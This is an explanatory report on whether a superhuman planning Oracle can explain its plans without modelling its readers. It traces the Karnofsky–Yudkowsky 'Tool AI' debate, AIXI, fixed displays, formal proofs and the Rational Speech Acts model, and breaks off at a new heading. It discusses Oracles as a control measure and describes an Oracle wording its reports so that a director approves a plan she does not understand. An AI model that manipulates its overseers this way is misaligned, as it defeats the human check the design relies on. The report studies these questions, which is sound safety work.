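# Can a superhuman planning Oracle explain its plans without reasoning about what people will understand?

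## What is a planning Oracle, and what is being asked about its thoughts?

A planning Oracle is an artificial intelligence (AI) that searches for plans and reports them to people, but does not carry them out. The idea comes from a debate about how to build machines that plan better than any person but still leave people in charge. Someone has to understand a plan before deciding whether to act on it, and a superhuman planner may reach its plans by steps that no person would take. So the machine, or something attached to it, has to explain the plan. The question is whether it can do that without internally working out what its readers will understand.

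The question dates from 2012. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published his reasons for not recommending donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Among other things, he thought the Institute had neglected a safer kind of machine, one that only displays its conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), where the phrase "planning Oracle" comes from. In the discussion below that reply, he doubted that such a machine could tell people its plans without reasoning about which statements they would understand. He made an exception for a machine whose thoughts were readable to begin with or could be translated by something that does not reason about readers.

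### Agents, tools and Oracles

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* contrasts two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. An agent then executes A, whereas a tool summarises the calculation "in a user-friendly manner", showing what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

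He had sketched the same design in code a year earlier, in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute. The program that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed runs through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each one from the data, scores that outcome by what the user wants, and keeps whichever action is in the lead. In symbols, it finds

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \, U(f(a, D))$$

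where $f$ is the function that predicts outcomes and $U$ is the function that scores them. The last line of the code is an instruction to report $a^*$. Karnofsky thought that only $f$ had to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers. Reporting would fall to an interface like that of Google Maps, which would break the action into parts and display predictions for different times and conditions. He asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn picked the predictor. Yudkowsky's doubt about understanding falls on the reporting line, and in particular on how much work the words "user-friendly" are doing.

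*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Karnofsky's tool fits that definition, and he himself called it a form of Oracle in the 2011 emails. By 2012 he wanted to distinguish the two. The Oracles he had read about were restrained agents, either locked in a box with goals of their own or given a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully. He argued that a tool has no overarching goal, so there is no reason to expect trickery when it displays its results. This report uses "planning Oracle" for both, because either machine has to explain a plan to a person.

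The design is attractive because a person decides whether to act on the AI's plan. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) gives the usual reason for thinking it safer, which is that such an AI can influence the world only through its user. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would list both and let its user choose.

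Even defenders of that protection grant that it has limits. Karnofsky called his own design enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, since it would help its users get whatever they wanted. Tallinn pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn the Oracle into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and then performing that action. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) stresses that even a perfectly confined Oracle affects the world through its answers. The person in the middle is a safeguard only to the extent that they understand what the Oracle is proposing.

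Researchers still use the Oracle as a model of an AI that gives advice. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that advises two opponents, a defender and an attacker, without knowing which of them is reading. They prove that, for a broad class of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, if the public advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy, then an attacker who is at least as good at computing and can solve certain systems of equations can always compute his own. They assume that both players have all the information they need to interpret the advice. This is reasonable in a theorem about helping and harming, but for a superhuman planner with human readers, it assumes away what Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

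### Choosing words by their effects

Yudkowsky's worry was about "consequentialist" thinking. In discussions of AI, this means a way of selecting actions, whatever their moral quality. The word has a different meaning in ethics, where it names the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the AI sense as doing X because one forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. The process has to predict what each option would bring about and rank the predicted results.

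Speech can work this way. A doctor whose patient has tested negative could say "your test was negative", but she expects a frightened patient to hear bad news in that word, so she says "we found no sign of the disease". She has predicted the effects of two sentences and picked the one with the better effect. Suppose the clinic also sends a standard letter that has always read "we found no sign of the disease". The patient gets the same words, but the computer that prints the letter doesn't predict how anyone will react. A clear explanation alone therefore doesn't show whether consequentialist reasoning produced it. That depends on the process behind it, which is why the dispute is about an Oracle's thoughts as well as its output.

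The doctor has a listener model, which the printer lacks. A listener model is whatever inside a speaker represents what the hearer or reader knows, believes or will understand. It can be crude (patients do not know medical jargon) or specific (this patient stopped listening after the word "tumour"). It need not be conscious. In a machine, it might be a pattern in some numbers that happens to track how much the reader knows, rather than a separate component.

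### Three ways to get a plan across

Suppose a hospital asks a planning Oracle how to shorten its waiting times, and the Oracle finds a schedule that works far better than anything the staff have tried. Broadly, three designs might let the staff learn what the plan is and why it should work.

In the case that is simplest to describe, people can read the Oracle's thoughts as they stand. It searches using concepts that people have, such as clinics, nurses and idle laboratories, so a person who looks inside finds steps like "the laboratory is idle on Tuesday mornings, so move the blood tests there". The record of the thinking is already an explanation, so nobody has to compose one. But the Oracle can only think in ways people can follow. If the best schedules depend on regularities for which nobody has a concept, this Oracle either misses them or stops being readable.

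Another possibility is to let the Oracle reason in any way and convert the result with a procedure that takes no account of the reader. A fixed display, such as Karnofsky's interface, does this for the plan. It prints the schedule as a timetable, perhaps with a chart of predicted waiting times, and the surgeon and the receptionist get the same chart. A translator is more ambitious because it converts the system's internal states into sentences that describe the reasoning behind the plan. A translator that ignored the reader would be roughly like a bilingual dictionary, which pairs French and English words by meaning without predicting who will look them up or what that person will make of them. It is much harder to say whether anything like a dictionary could exist for the internal states of an alien planner.

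The remaining design chooses its statements by predicting the reader. The Oracle generates several candidate explanations, estimates what the hospital's director would believe after reading each, and outputs the one with the best predicted result. If $m$ is a possible message and $b(m)$ is the belief that the Oracle expects the message to produce, then the Oracle is solving a second optimisation problem on top of the first:

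$$m^* = \arg\max_m \, V(b(m))$$

Here $V$ is a score for beliefs, such as how closely the director's picture of the plan matches the Oracle's predictions. A fixed display computes $m = R(a^*)$ without any such step, using the same rule $R$ for every reader.

Yudkowsky thought that people who imagine a machine simply "showing" its plan are picturing one of the designs without prediction and underestimating how hard it would be to build. A real system could mix the designs, for example by putting a tailored paragraph under a fixed timetable, so it helps to ask where any knowledge of the reader entered each part of an explanation.

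### When the modelling happens, and what the model is for

Someone or something nearly always takes the reader into account at some point. Google Maps draws roads as lines and uses colour for traffic because its designers knew what drivers would understand. They built that knowledge into the program, which can now apply it without predicting anything about the driver. The clinic's letter is a similar case.

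At the other extreme, the system models its listener at run time, while it is speaking. An Oracle does this if it compares candidate explanations by their predicted effect on the director. Unlike a timetable, it could adapt to a reader whom its designers never thought of.

Training time lies in between, and it causes most of the difficulty. Modern AI systems learn much of what they do from examples and scores. Suppose developers train an Oracle by having it explain thousands of plans to test readers, and reinforce the explanations that leave readers best informed. Training then selects explanations by their effect on understanding, but the finished Oracle may only produce the kind of sentences that worked, much as an experienced doctor says "no sign of the disease" without thinking about it any more. This is usually called amortised reasoning, which means that the reasoning is done during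 training and the system uses the results without repeating the work. Whether such an Oracle reasons about what its readers understand depends on the period in question. Something plainly did that reasoning at some point in the system's history, but whether any of it happens while the Oracle speaks depends on what the training left inside it. People who use the same words for both questions can argue for a long time without disagreeing about any fact.

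The purpose of a listener model matters as much as its timing. A system can hold one and make no use of it in choosing its words. For a planner this is quite likely, because plans tend to involve people. An Oracle cannot schedule a hospital well without some idea of how patients and nurses behave, and the same knowledge could tell it how they read. Tallinn made a related point in 2011 when he suggested that Karnofsky's machine would be safe only if it fell well below human level in something crucial, for example in predicting people. (Karnofsky did not accept that his machine had to be narrow in this way, though he did think that precise predictions of human actions might be impossible for any intelligence.)

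A system can also use its model of the listener to make itself understood, as the doctor does. In that case, the score $V$ rewards accurate beliefs. Or it can use the model to change what the listener does. For example, the Oracle could word its report so that the director will approve the schedule, whether or not she understands it. The formulas for these two cases differ only in $V$, and the system predicts the reader and searches over messages in the same way. This is why some people consider an Oracle that models its readers a hazard even when its designers only wanted clarity.

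### Language models, in brief

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were arguing about machines that did not exist. Much of today's evidence on their argument comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text, most of it written by people. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training then adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers, from a second model that has learned to predict those people's choices, or from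 an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. Both stages of training can bring in knowledge of readers, since people mostly write to be understood and raters tend to prefer answers they can follow.

A language model's activations and its chain of thought might both count as its thoughts. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. Anyone with access to the model can inspect them, but they are long lists of unlabeled values. The chain of thought is the text the model writes for itself before it answers, often in ordinary English. It resembles the readable design because a person can read it directly, but it may not be a full or faithful account of the computation, which happens in the activations.

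## Why would an Oracle have to reason about its reader, and could a fixed display avoid it?

The dispute turns on one line of code. In May 2011 Karnofsky was trying to persuade Tallinn that a powerful planner could simply report its results. The first program in the emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn has only two lines: one predicts what would follow from a hypothetical action, and the other prints the prediction. Five days later Karnofsky sent the longer program from the opening section. Slightly simplified, it reads:

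```
utility = what the user wants
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if utility(outcome) beats the best score so far:
        leading_action = action
report(leading_action)
```

The loop does the planning, but a person learns about the plan only through the last line. Karnofsky described what the report would look like but gave no code for producing it.

### What the code leaves out

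Yudkowsky quoted the program in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* and called four parts of it "magical", meaning that nobody had yet said how they would work. The program has to determine what the user wants. It needs a model of the world good enough to predict the results of actions. It has to find good plans without trying every possible action, since there are far too many, and then explain the result to the user.

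The difficulty of planning makes plans harder to explain, as Yudkowsky's example of the Rubik's Cube helps to show. Anyone can compute exactly what a given series of turns does to the cube. Even so, on his account, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that never needs more than 20 to solve any position. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing code that works quite differently from a human brain. Yudkowsky expected that a planner able to beat people at hard problems would have to invent such methods itself. If so, an honest explanation of why it chose a plan would partly describe a search that no person would have carried out.

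His next example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue tells a player to move a pawn or lose the game. The player asks why, and the answer is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that the program has scored by a rule of thumb. Printing the tree would be easy, but a person looking at one position per second would need about 32 years to see a billion positions. A chess coach might say "otherwise your rook gets trapped", which leaves out nearly the whole tree and is much more useful. To find that sentence, the coach has to know which features of a position chess players recognise.

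Yudkowsky also imagined an Oracle that recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer. People cannot work out that the protein will fold as the Oracle predicts. They could test the prediction by making the protein and seeing how it folds, but they still wouldn't know how the Oracle arrived at it.

Yudkowsky thought that after a dozen answers they couldn't understand, users would ask for plans they could, and the designers would add understandability to whatever the machine maximises. Someone would then have to turn the word "understandable" into a calculation. In Yudkowsky's rough version, the machine models both the user and the universe, predicts how closely the user's picture will match the universe after each possible explanation, and uses those predictions to select one. The machine is then choosing its words by their effects on the user. *What exactly is the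 difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?*, a reply to Karnofsky's original post, similarly denies that calling a design a tool makes the mathematics of safety any easier, though it allows that tools may be somewhat safer than agents.

### Printing the plans of AIXI

In the discussion below the *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky responded to the demand for precision. He needed an AI that was already exactly specified, so he chose AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent.

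AIXI receives a stream of sense data, which includes a reward signal, and sends out actions. It starts with no information about the world. It considers every computer program that would have produced the data received so far, given the actions it has taken, and treats each one as a hypothesis about how the world works. A program $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a hypothesis ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. AIXI then picks the actions with the highest expected total reward, averaging over all these programs by weight. No computer can run this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that someone had found an efficient approximation.

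Karnofsky proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. The program would "print" the policy in a form people can read and answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" using AIXI's own probabilities, but it would have no means of carrying out the policy. People would inspect the output and adjust the program until the policy looked safe and desirable, then implement it by other means. Once they had done this often enough to trust the policies, they could automate more. Karnofsky thought this was a better way to develop AI than settling a theory of safety in advance, because the developers would learn from experiments.

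He was asking for a fixed display, in which printing and answering would each use "some fixed algorithm" not driven by any utility function.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that AIXI couldn't represent the kind of purpose Karnofsky had in mind, however its plans were printed. AIXI can maximise any function of its own sense data, but nobody knew how to give it a goal that depended on anything beyond that data, such as whether a patient recovers.

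Yudkowsky thought the printing stage was also hopeless, because readable output was impossible for AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs. One might describe the world in terms of atoms, another in quantum fields, and another in something that nobody has a word for. The programmers know only that each one ends by predicting whether the next piece of sense data will be a 0 or a 1. AIXI's forecast averages over the whole collection, so there is no single picture of the world to print. Its plans are "naked motor outputs", and a faithful printout of the policy would show that after a certain string of a million bits, the machine should send 0110. Yudkowsky thought that Karnofsky was imagining AIXI as "a sort of spirit containing thoughts", which a simple procedure could expose to view.

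Another participant objected that AIXI is easier to inspect than this suggests, because programs are not black boxes. One could sample the futures that AIXI predicts, together with the programs that generate them, and look at both. The programs would probably be very hard to read, because AIXI gives more weight to short ones, but nobody would have obfuscated them on purpose. The objection seems right about at least some of a plan's effects. If AIXI's sense data include video, a fixed display can play the video that AIXI predicts it will receive when someone follows the policy, and nobody has to interpret the programs to watch it. But the video only shows what happens in front of the camera, and it doesn't explain why the policy leads there. Someone would also have to decide which of the predicted futures to watch, and for how long.

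### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky never set out his case as a formal argument, and his comment on AIXI runs several points together. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. A superhuman planner represents the world and its plans in terms that are not human concepts.
2. Far more is true of any plan than a person could read.
3. So something has to select the few statements that the person will get.
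4. To select statements that produce understanding, the selector has to predict what the reader will make of them.
5. Choosing statements by their predicted effect on a reader is consequentialist reasoning.

If all of this holds, then an Oracle that reliably makes its plans understood contains some consequentialist reasoning about its readers.

The last step is true by the definition of "consequentialist" used in this debate, even though the effect is only a belief in someone's head. Yudkowsky suspected that human brains do this whenever people talk, though talking doesn't feel that way.

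Alien concepts and quantity are independent problems. An Oracle that thought entirely in terms of nurses and laboratories would still have to leave most of its conclusions out of any report. A plan with only three consequences might still be impossible to explain if all three involved something people have no concept of. AIXI has both problems in their worst form, which makes it an extreme example to generalise from. Yudkowsky said later in the exchange that he didn't mean to suggest that every AI would share AIXI's difficulties.

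His description of an explaining machine translates directly into a formula:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{match}(b(m), w)\,\big]$$

Here $w$ is the world as it would be if people carried out the plan, and $b(m)$ is what the reader will believe after reading the message $m$. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything the Oracle is unsure about, including how the reader will react. This is the second optimisation problem from the opening section, with accuracy as the score for beliefs. There are many ways to define the match. A simple one adds up the reader's errors and weights each by its importance:

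$$\text{match}(b, w) = -\sum_i v_i\,(b_i - w_i)^2$$

For each possible consequence $i$, $w_i$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, $b_i$ is the probability the reader assigns to it, and $v_i$ is how much it matters to her. A perfect match between $b_i$ and $w_i$ for every consequence scores zero, and anything worse scores below zero.

### The overwritten music collection

Yudkowsky's example was a plan that frees up a great deal of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. The machine would mention the music only if something in it treated music as worth mentioning. He considered telling it to report all changes to files, but then it would presumably have to report the changes to its own internal files as well. A description detailed enough to include everything anyone cares about would be practically endless.

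Suppose the plan has a million consequences and the report has room for twenty. Reading the full list at five seconds per item would take nearly 1,400 hours, or about 35 working weeks. There are roughly $4 \times 10^{101}$ ways to choose twenty items, and a program that chose at random would include the loss of the music in about one of every 50,000 reports.

Suppose the loss of the music has an importance of 1,000 and a change to an obscure system setting has an importance of 1. The reader starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the plan will destroy her music. If the report leaves this out, her error alone adds $1{,}000 \times 0.99^2$, or about 980 points, to the penalty. If the report mentions it plainly and her estimate rises to 98%, that falls to 0.4 points. She had no opinion about the system setting, so leaving it out to make room adds only about a quarter of a point. Including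 the music therefore lowers the total penalty far more than including the setting would.

But this much does not require reasoning about what the reader will understand. A programmer could have supplied a table of importance weights, with a large number next to "destroys personal files that people cannot replace", and a fixed display could print the twenty consequences with the largest weights. The table describes what people care about and contains no information about how they read. So far, the example shows that the display needs information about human values, a need Yudkowsky also emphasised, and that information is already hard to supply.

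The Oracle has to predict what the reader will believe when it chooses its wording. "The plan reclaims space used by media files" and "The plan erases everyone's music" are both true, and both cover the loss of the music. If the Oracle expects the bland version to raise the reader's estimate only to 10%, the penalty for that version is 810 points, compared with 0.4 for the blunt one. No table of importance weights can distinguish the two sentences, because they report the same event with the same weight. Their penalties differ only because of $b(m)$, the belief that each sentence produces. The Oracle therefore has to predict that belief unless someone has already chosen the sentence for it.

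There is a related problem with the vocabulary of a fixed display. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two plans both get his grandmother out of a burning house, but one destroys her music collection and the other leaves it intact. A display that can only say "grandmother rescued" or "grandmother not rescued" gives both plans the same description. He concluded that a language for describing effects should never lump together outcomes that people value very differently. If $d(s)$ is the description of an outcome $s$ and $U(s)$ is its value to the people concerned, then the requirement is:

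$$d(s) = d(s') \;\Rightarrow\; |U(s) - U(s')| \text{ is small}$$

A fixed form with twenty yes-or-no boxes can give about a million different descriptions, but a million yes-or-no consequences can combine in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ ways. Each completed form therefore covers a vast number of outcomes, and its designers have to hope those outcomes differ only in ways nobody minds. Adding boxes would help until the form became too long to read.

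### How much Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions in which an Oracle might not have to model its listeners, readable thoughts and a translator that ignores the reader. He called these "not unthinkable", and added that "this would at the least be hard". He said that doing without such a model was impossible only for AIXI. This conclusion is much weaker than the proof that people sometimes remember, in which every Oracle must model its listeners.

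He took the first of these exceptions seriously enough to plan on it, which suggests he didn't think readable thoughts were impossible. In the same discussion he wrote that his own approach to safe AI would try to confine the early system to concepts people can follow, prefer algorithms whose reasons for their outputs people can understand, and slow the machine down so that its programmers could monitor it. He expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty, and possibly the point where his plans would fail, since most AI algorithms aren't readable by default.

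One working Oracle that explained its plans without a listener model would refute the claim that listener models are unavoidable. It would refute the weaker claim, that such an Oracle is hard to build, only if it had also been easy to build. This difference mattered again in 2022, when people began to argue about whether language models had proved Yudkowsky wrong.

The steps of the argument also don't support the stronger claim. Something has to select what to display, but that doesn't mean the selector has to predict the reader. A program can select effects by their size or their position on a programmer's list, using rules that don't mention the reader. Whether the result is understandable then depends on how good the rules are. Whether anyone could write good enough rules for a superhuman planner is an engineering question that no definition can settle, and Yudkowsky's argument gives a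 reason to doubt that they could.

### Maps and blueprints

Karnofsky replied that the problems sounded very difficult in the abstract, but that ordinary software developers solve them all the time. His example was Google Maps, which works from limited inputs and doesn't think the way he does. He would learn nothing from a dump of its calculations. Yet it predicts the outside world well and draws a route map that shows him what it recommends, roughly why, and what else will happen along the way. So a program can do calculations that no user could follow and still convey its plan, without reasoning about the user while it runs.

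A commenter made the same point with more examples. A car's route can be shown on a map, a transistor design in a blueprint, and a software design in a standard kind of diagram. Someone who wants to know why the transistor works can be shown the simulator. Much of what people would want from an Oracle, such as hardware designs and cures, would be hopeless to convey in English anyway.

This considerably weakens Yudkowsky's examples, because he tended to imagine a machine that talks. An engineer would rather have the drawing of a transistor than twenty well-chosen sentences about it, and she has trained for years to find what she needs in such drawings. Someone still has to select the relevant details, but she does it herself. Even chess fits fairly well. Chess programs usually show everyone the same display, which gives a score and the line of play the program predicts for both sides. Where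 a beginner sees only a list of moves, a strong player can often tell which threats the program's choice addresses.

Karnofsky's question-answering tool goes further in this direction, since the reader can ask about whatever concerns her. Arranging the consequences in a menu would help too. With twenty entries at each level, she could reach any of three million items in five choices. A reader who thinks to ask about her music can find out what will happen to it without the machine having to guess that she would care.

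However, the user of a fixed menu has to think of what to look up. Someone who asks for more storage space has no particular reason to open the menu's music branch, and a superhuman plan may well affect things that nobody thought were connected to it. Yudkowsky also noted that "What is the effect on X?" really means "What are the effects on X that I care about?". A tool that answers the literal question returns another long list, and someone has to shorten it.

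### What a display's designer has to know in advance

Yudkowsky did not think Google Maps was a fair comparison. He complained that everyone in these debates treats a favourite analogy as settling the matter, and he offered a harder case: the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. By his account, the entry blended 107 different algorithms, and he suggested asking it why it had recommended a particular film. Karnofsky replied that its builders probably had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations and had used them to improve it. He called this an intuition, and neither of them gave any evidence about what the builders could see.

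Still, it's easy to say what a fixed display could do with such a system. Suppose the blend is a weighted sum, so that the predicted rating is

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{107} w_k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the prediction of algorithm $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The display can list all 107 contributions. The list is short and complete, and every line in it is true. A developer could use it to discover that algorithm 43 had gone wrong. A viewer who wanted to know what she would enjoy about the film would learn nothing, because "algorithm 43 added 0.12 stars" isn't about anything in the film. This is a problem of concepts alone, since a person can read 107 lines in a few minutes.

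Google Maps doesn't have to reason about its reader because its answers are always routes, and people had been drawing routes on maps for centuries before the software existed. Its designers could therefore work out in advance how to explain one kind of plan to one kind of reader.

Yudkowsky was talking about algorithms inside the Oracle that reason about what people understand. If a designer worked out years ago that drivers notice red, the program that draws the red line is not reasoning about drivers. So it seems unfair to object, as people sometimes do, that Karnofsky's fixed display contains a model of the listener after all. A display of this kind is a real example of what Yudkowsky thought would be hard to build, though it can only explain the sorts of thing its designers expected it to have to explain.

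Another participant in the 2012 discussion saw this as the main difference between Google Maps and a general planner. Drawing a line on a map solves one problem, but an Oracle that can plan anything needs a way to communicate anything. Its programmers would have to make it work out for itself whether a map, a diagram or a timetable would be useful for a given plan, and they would have to tell it what "useful" means. But a program that picks the most useful display for a reader again has to compare outputs by their effects.

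One way around this is to replace the single general display with many narrow ones and a program that sends each plan to the right one. A commenter on the same thread described a similar general tool, in which one component decides which specialised tools to use and another selects which of their answers to show the user. Such a system could handle many kinds of plan, but the second component still has to choose what to show the user, which is the task the argument is about. It could choose by fixed rules, such as showing a map if the plan includes a route, but its choices would then be only as good as those rules.

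A commenter who signs as Eli designed a planning Oracle to avoid the pitfalls Yudkowsky had described. A parser works out what the user is asking for. A simulator generates plans that would achieve it, perhaps millions of them, and a model of human preferences ranks them. The user then explores the best plans through an interface that shows how each would play out over time. So far this resembles Karnofsky's design with a better visual display. But the interface also has to explain each plan in very simple terms and, where the plan depends on science the AI has just invented, write whole textbooks about it. It must point out the consequences that the preference model predicts would upset the user most.

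That last feature would catch the overwritten music, but it works by predicting the reader's reaction. Eli recognised that if the human model is missing something people care about, a plan could rank highly while containing something abhorrent, and the interface would not flag it. The simulation on its own is a fixed display. Eli added a model of the users to make sure they would notice what mattered and understand new science. One design is weak evidence, but it suggests that people will accept a fixed display for familiar kinds of plan and start to want one that models them when a plan contains surprises.

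### A checked proof as a fixed display

A fixed display is most likely to work in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in complete detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. It applies the same rules whether a person or an alien intelligence found the proof, and it has no information about who wrote the proof or who will read it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as stated follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the kernel.

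A formal proof addresses one of Yudkowsky's complaints, that the users of his imagined Oracle had to take its answers on faith. With a proof they don't, even if it is a million lines long and nobody ever reads it. The display can therefore establish that an answer is correct without any model of the listener, but it leaves readers to understand the answer on their own.

Suppose a language model writes several hundred mathematical manuscripts and supplies Lean proofs for many of the results. Only the Lean files would meet Karnofsky's condition. The manuscripts would not be fixed displays, because the model would have composed them as prose for people to read, and readers would have to check the results without Lean proofs themselves.

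Even for the formally proved results, a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, because Lean can't. Suppose a theorem is meant to show that every object of a certain kind has some remarkable property, but a slip in the definitions means that no objects of that kind exist. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean's kernel accepts it because it can't detect that the author meant something else.

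She also wants to know why the result is true and what else she could do with the method. In a long formal proof, the step that contains the new idea looks much like the thousands of steps that any student could fill in, and the kernel can check the proof without distinguishing them. If she has time to read only twenty of the manuscripts, the certificates don't help her choose, because every proof that passes gets the same verdict.

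Formal proofs would help less with most plans than with mathematics. A proof can establish that a hospital schedule gives every nurse two days off a week and never books the same room twice. To prove that waiting times will fall, someone would have to supply assumptions about how patients and staff behave, and the conclusion would be only as reliable as those assumptions. If they come from the Oracle's own model of the world, people have to understand them before they can judge whether they are true.

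## Do people reason about their listeners when they speak?

When people talk, they choose a few of the many statements they could make, and they are usually understood. Yudkowsky suggested that they choose by consequentialist reasoning. If so, the best known explainers already work the way he thought an Oracle would have to. But perhaps an Oracle could explain its plans without predicting what its listeners will understand, if people can do the same.

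Linguists and psychologists have studied this for decades under the name "audience design", which means fitting what one says to what a particular listener knows. Almost all of them agree that people do this, but they disagree about how, and about how much of it happens while people are speaking.

### Grice on meaning something

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of speech as an attempt to affect someone. He proposed that a speaker who means something by an utterance intends to produce an effect in the hearer, such as a belief, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention.

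In one of Grice's examples, someone can inform Mr X about his wife by showing him a photograph of Mr Y being overly familiar with her, or by drawing a picture of the same scene. The photograph would convince Mr X even if he found it lying on the floor. He learns nothing about his wife from the drawing until he realises that somebody is trying to tell him something. Grice said that only the drawing means anything in the sense he was trying to define. Karnofsky's fixed display is supposed to work more like the photograph, since its reader doesn't have to guess what the machine was trying to convey.

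Grice described how hearers get from a speaker's words to what she means. They assume that she is cooperating, which involves telling the truth (Quality), giving as much information as the conversation needs (Quantity), staying relevant (Relation), and being brief and clear (Manner). Grice called these rules maxims. If she says "I ate some of the biscuits", the hearer concludes that some are left, because a cooperative speaker who had eaten them all would have said so.

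This fits Yudkowsky's suggestion well but isn't evidence for it, because Grice was analysing what it is to mean something and did not measure what happens in people's heads while they talk. A hearer can use Grice's steps to justify her conclusion about the biscuits even if her brain reached it by a shortcut.

### Grice's idea as a calculation

The Rational Speech Acts model, or RSA, turns this picture into probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build it up from an imaginary listener who takes everything literally:

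$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,[\![u]\!](s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, $u$ is an utterance, and $P(s)$ is how likely the listener thought $s$ was before hearing $u$. The term $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 if it is false. The sign $\propto$ means the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. So the literal listener rules out every state in which the utterance is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others the same.

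The speaker chooses her words by simulating this listener:

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

An utterance scores well if it would make the literal listener confident of the true state, but it loses points for $C(u)$, a penalty for things like length. The speaker's rationality is $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is zero, she picks utterances at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring one.

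Finally, a pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's choice:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S_1(u \mid s)$$

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. The speaker wants to identify one of them with a single word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". No word carries a penalty, $\alpha$ is 1, and the listener starts with no idea which object she means.

If she means the blue circle, "circle" would make the literal listener certain, while "blue" would leave him split evenly between two objects. With $\alpha$ at 1 and no costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the two words score 1 and 1/2. She therefore says "circle" with probability $1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3$. The same calculation for the other objects gives:

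| She means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When the pragmatic listener hears "blue", he considers that a speaker would say it half the time if she meant the blue square and a third of the time if she meant the blue circle. Rescaling 1/2 and 1/3 to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle. He leans towards the square because she had a better word for the circle and didn't use it. The inference is stronger if the speaker is stricter. With $\alpha$ at 4, she says "circle" for the blue circle about 94% of the time, and a listener who hears "blue" gives the square a probability of about 0.89.

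The RSA speaker is close to the explaining machine Yudkowsky described. As Scontras and colleagues show, her rule is a special case of a more general one, which is to choose the words that bring the listener's beliefs closest to her own. If $P_S(s)$ is the probability the speaker gives to each state, she maximises

$$U(u) = -\sum_s P_S(s)\,\log\frac{P_S(s)}{L_0(s \mid u)} - C(u)$$

The sum measures how far the listener's beliefs would be from the speaker's after he hears $u$. It serves the same purpose as the match between the user's picture and the universe in Yudkowsky's version, but scores errors differently. Scontras and colleagues also show that the speaker rule splits into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's Quality, Quantity and Manner.

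They say that the predictions of such models are consistently correct, and researchers have extended the approach to metaphor, exaggeration and politeness. This is good evidence that people often talk as if they were choosing words for their effect on a listener. But as with the clinic's standard letter, we can't tell from the words alone what process produced them.

People can't be doing the full calculation anyway. The speaker in the example has only four words to compare, but a vocabulary of 1,400 words allows about five million billion five-word strings, and nobody scores them all before answering a question.

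### Speakers who forget what their listeners can't see

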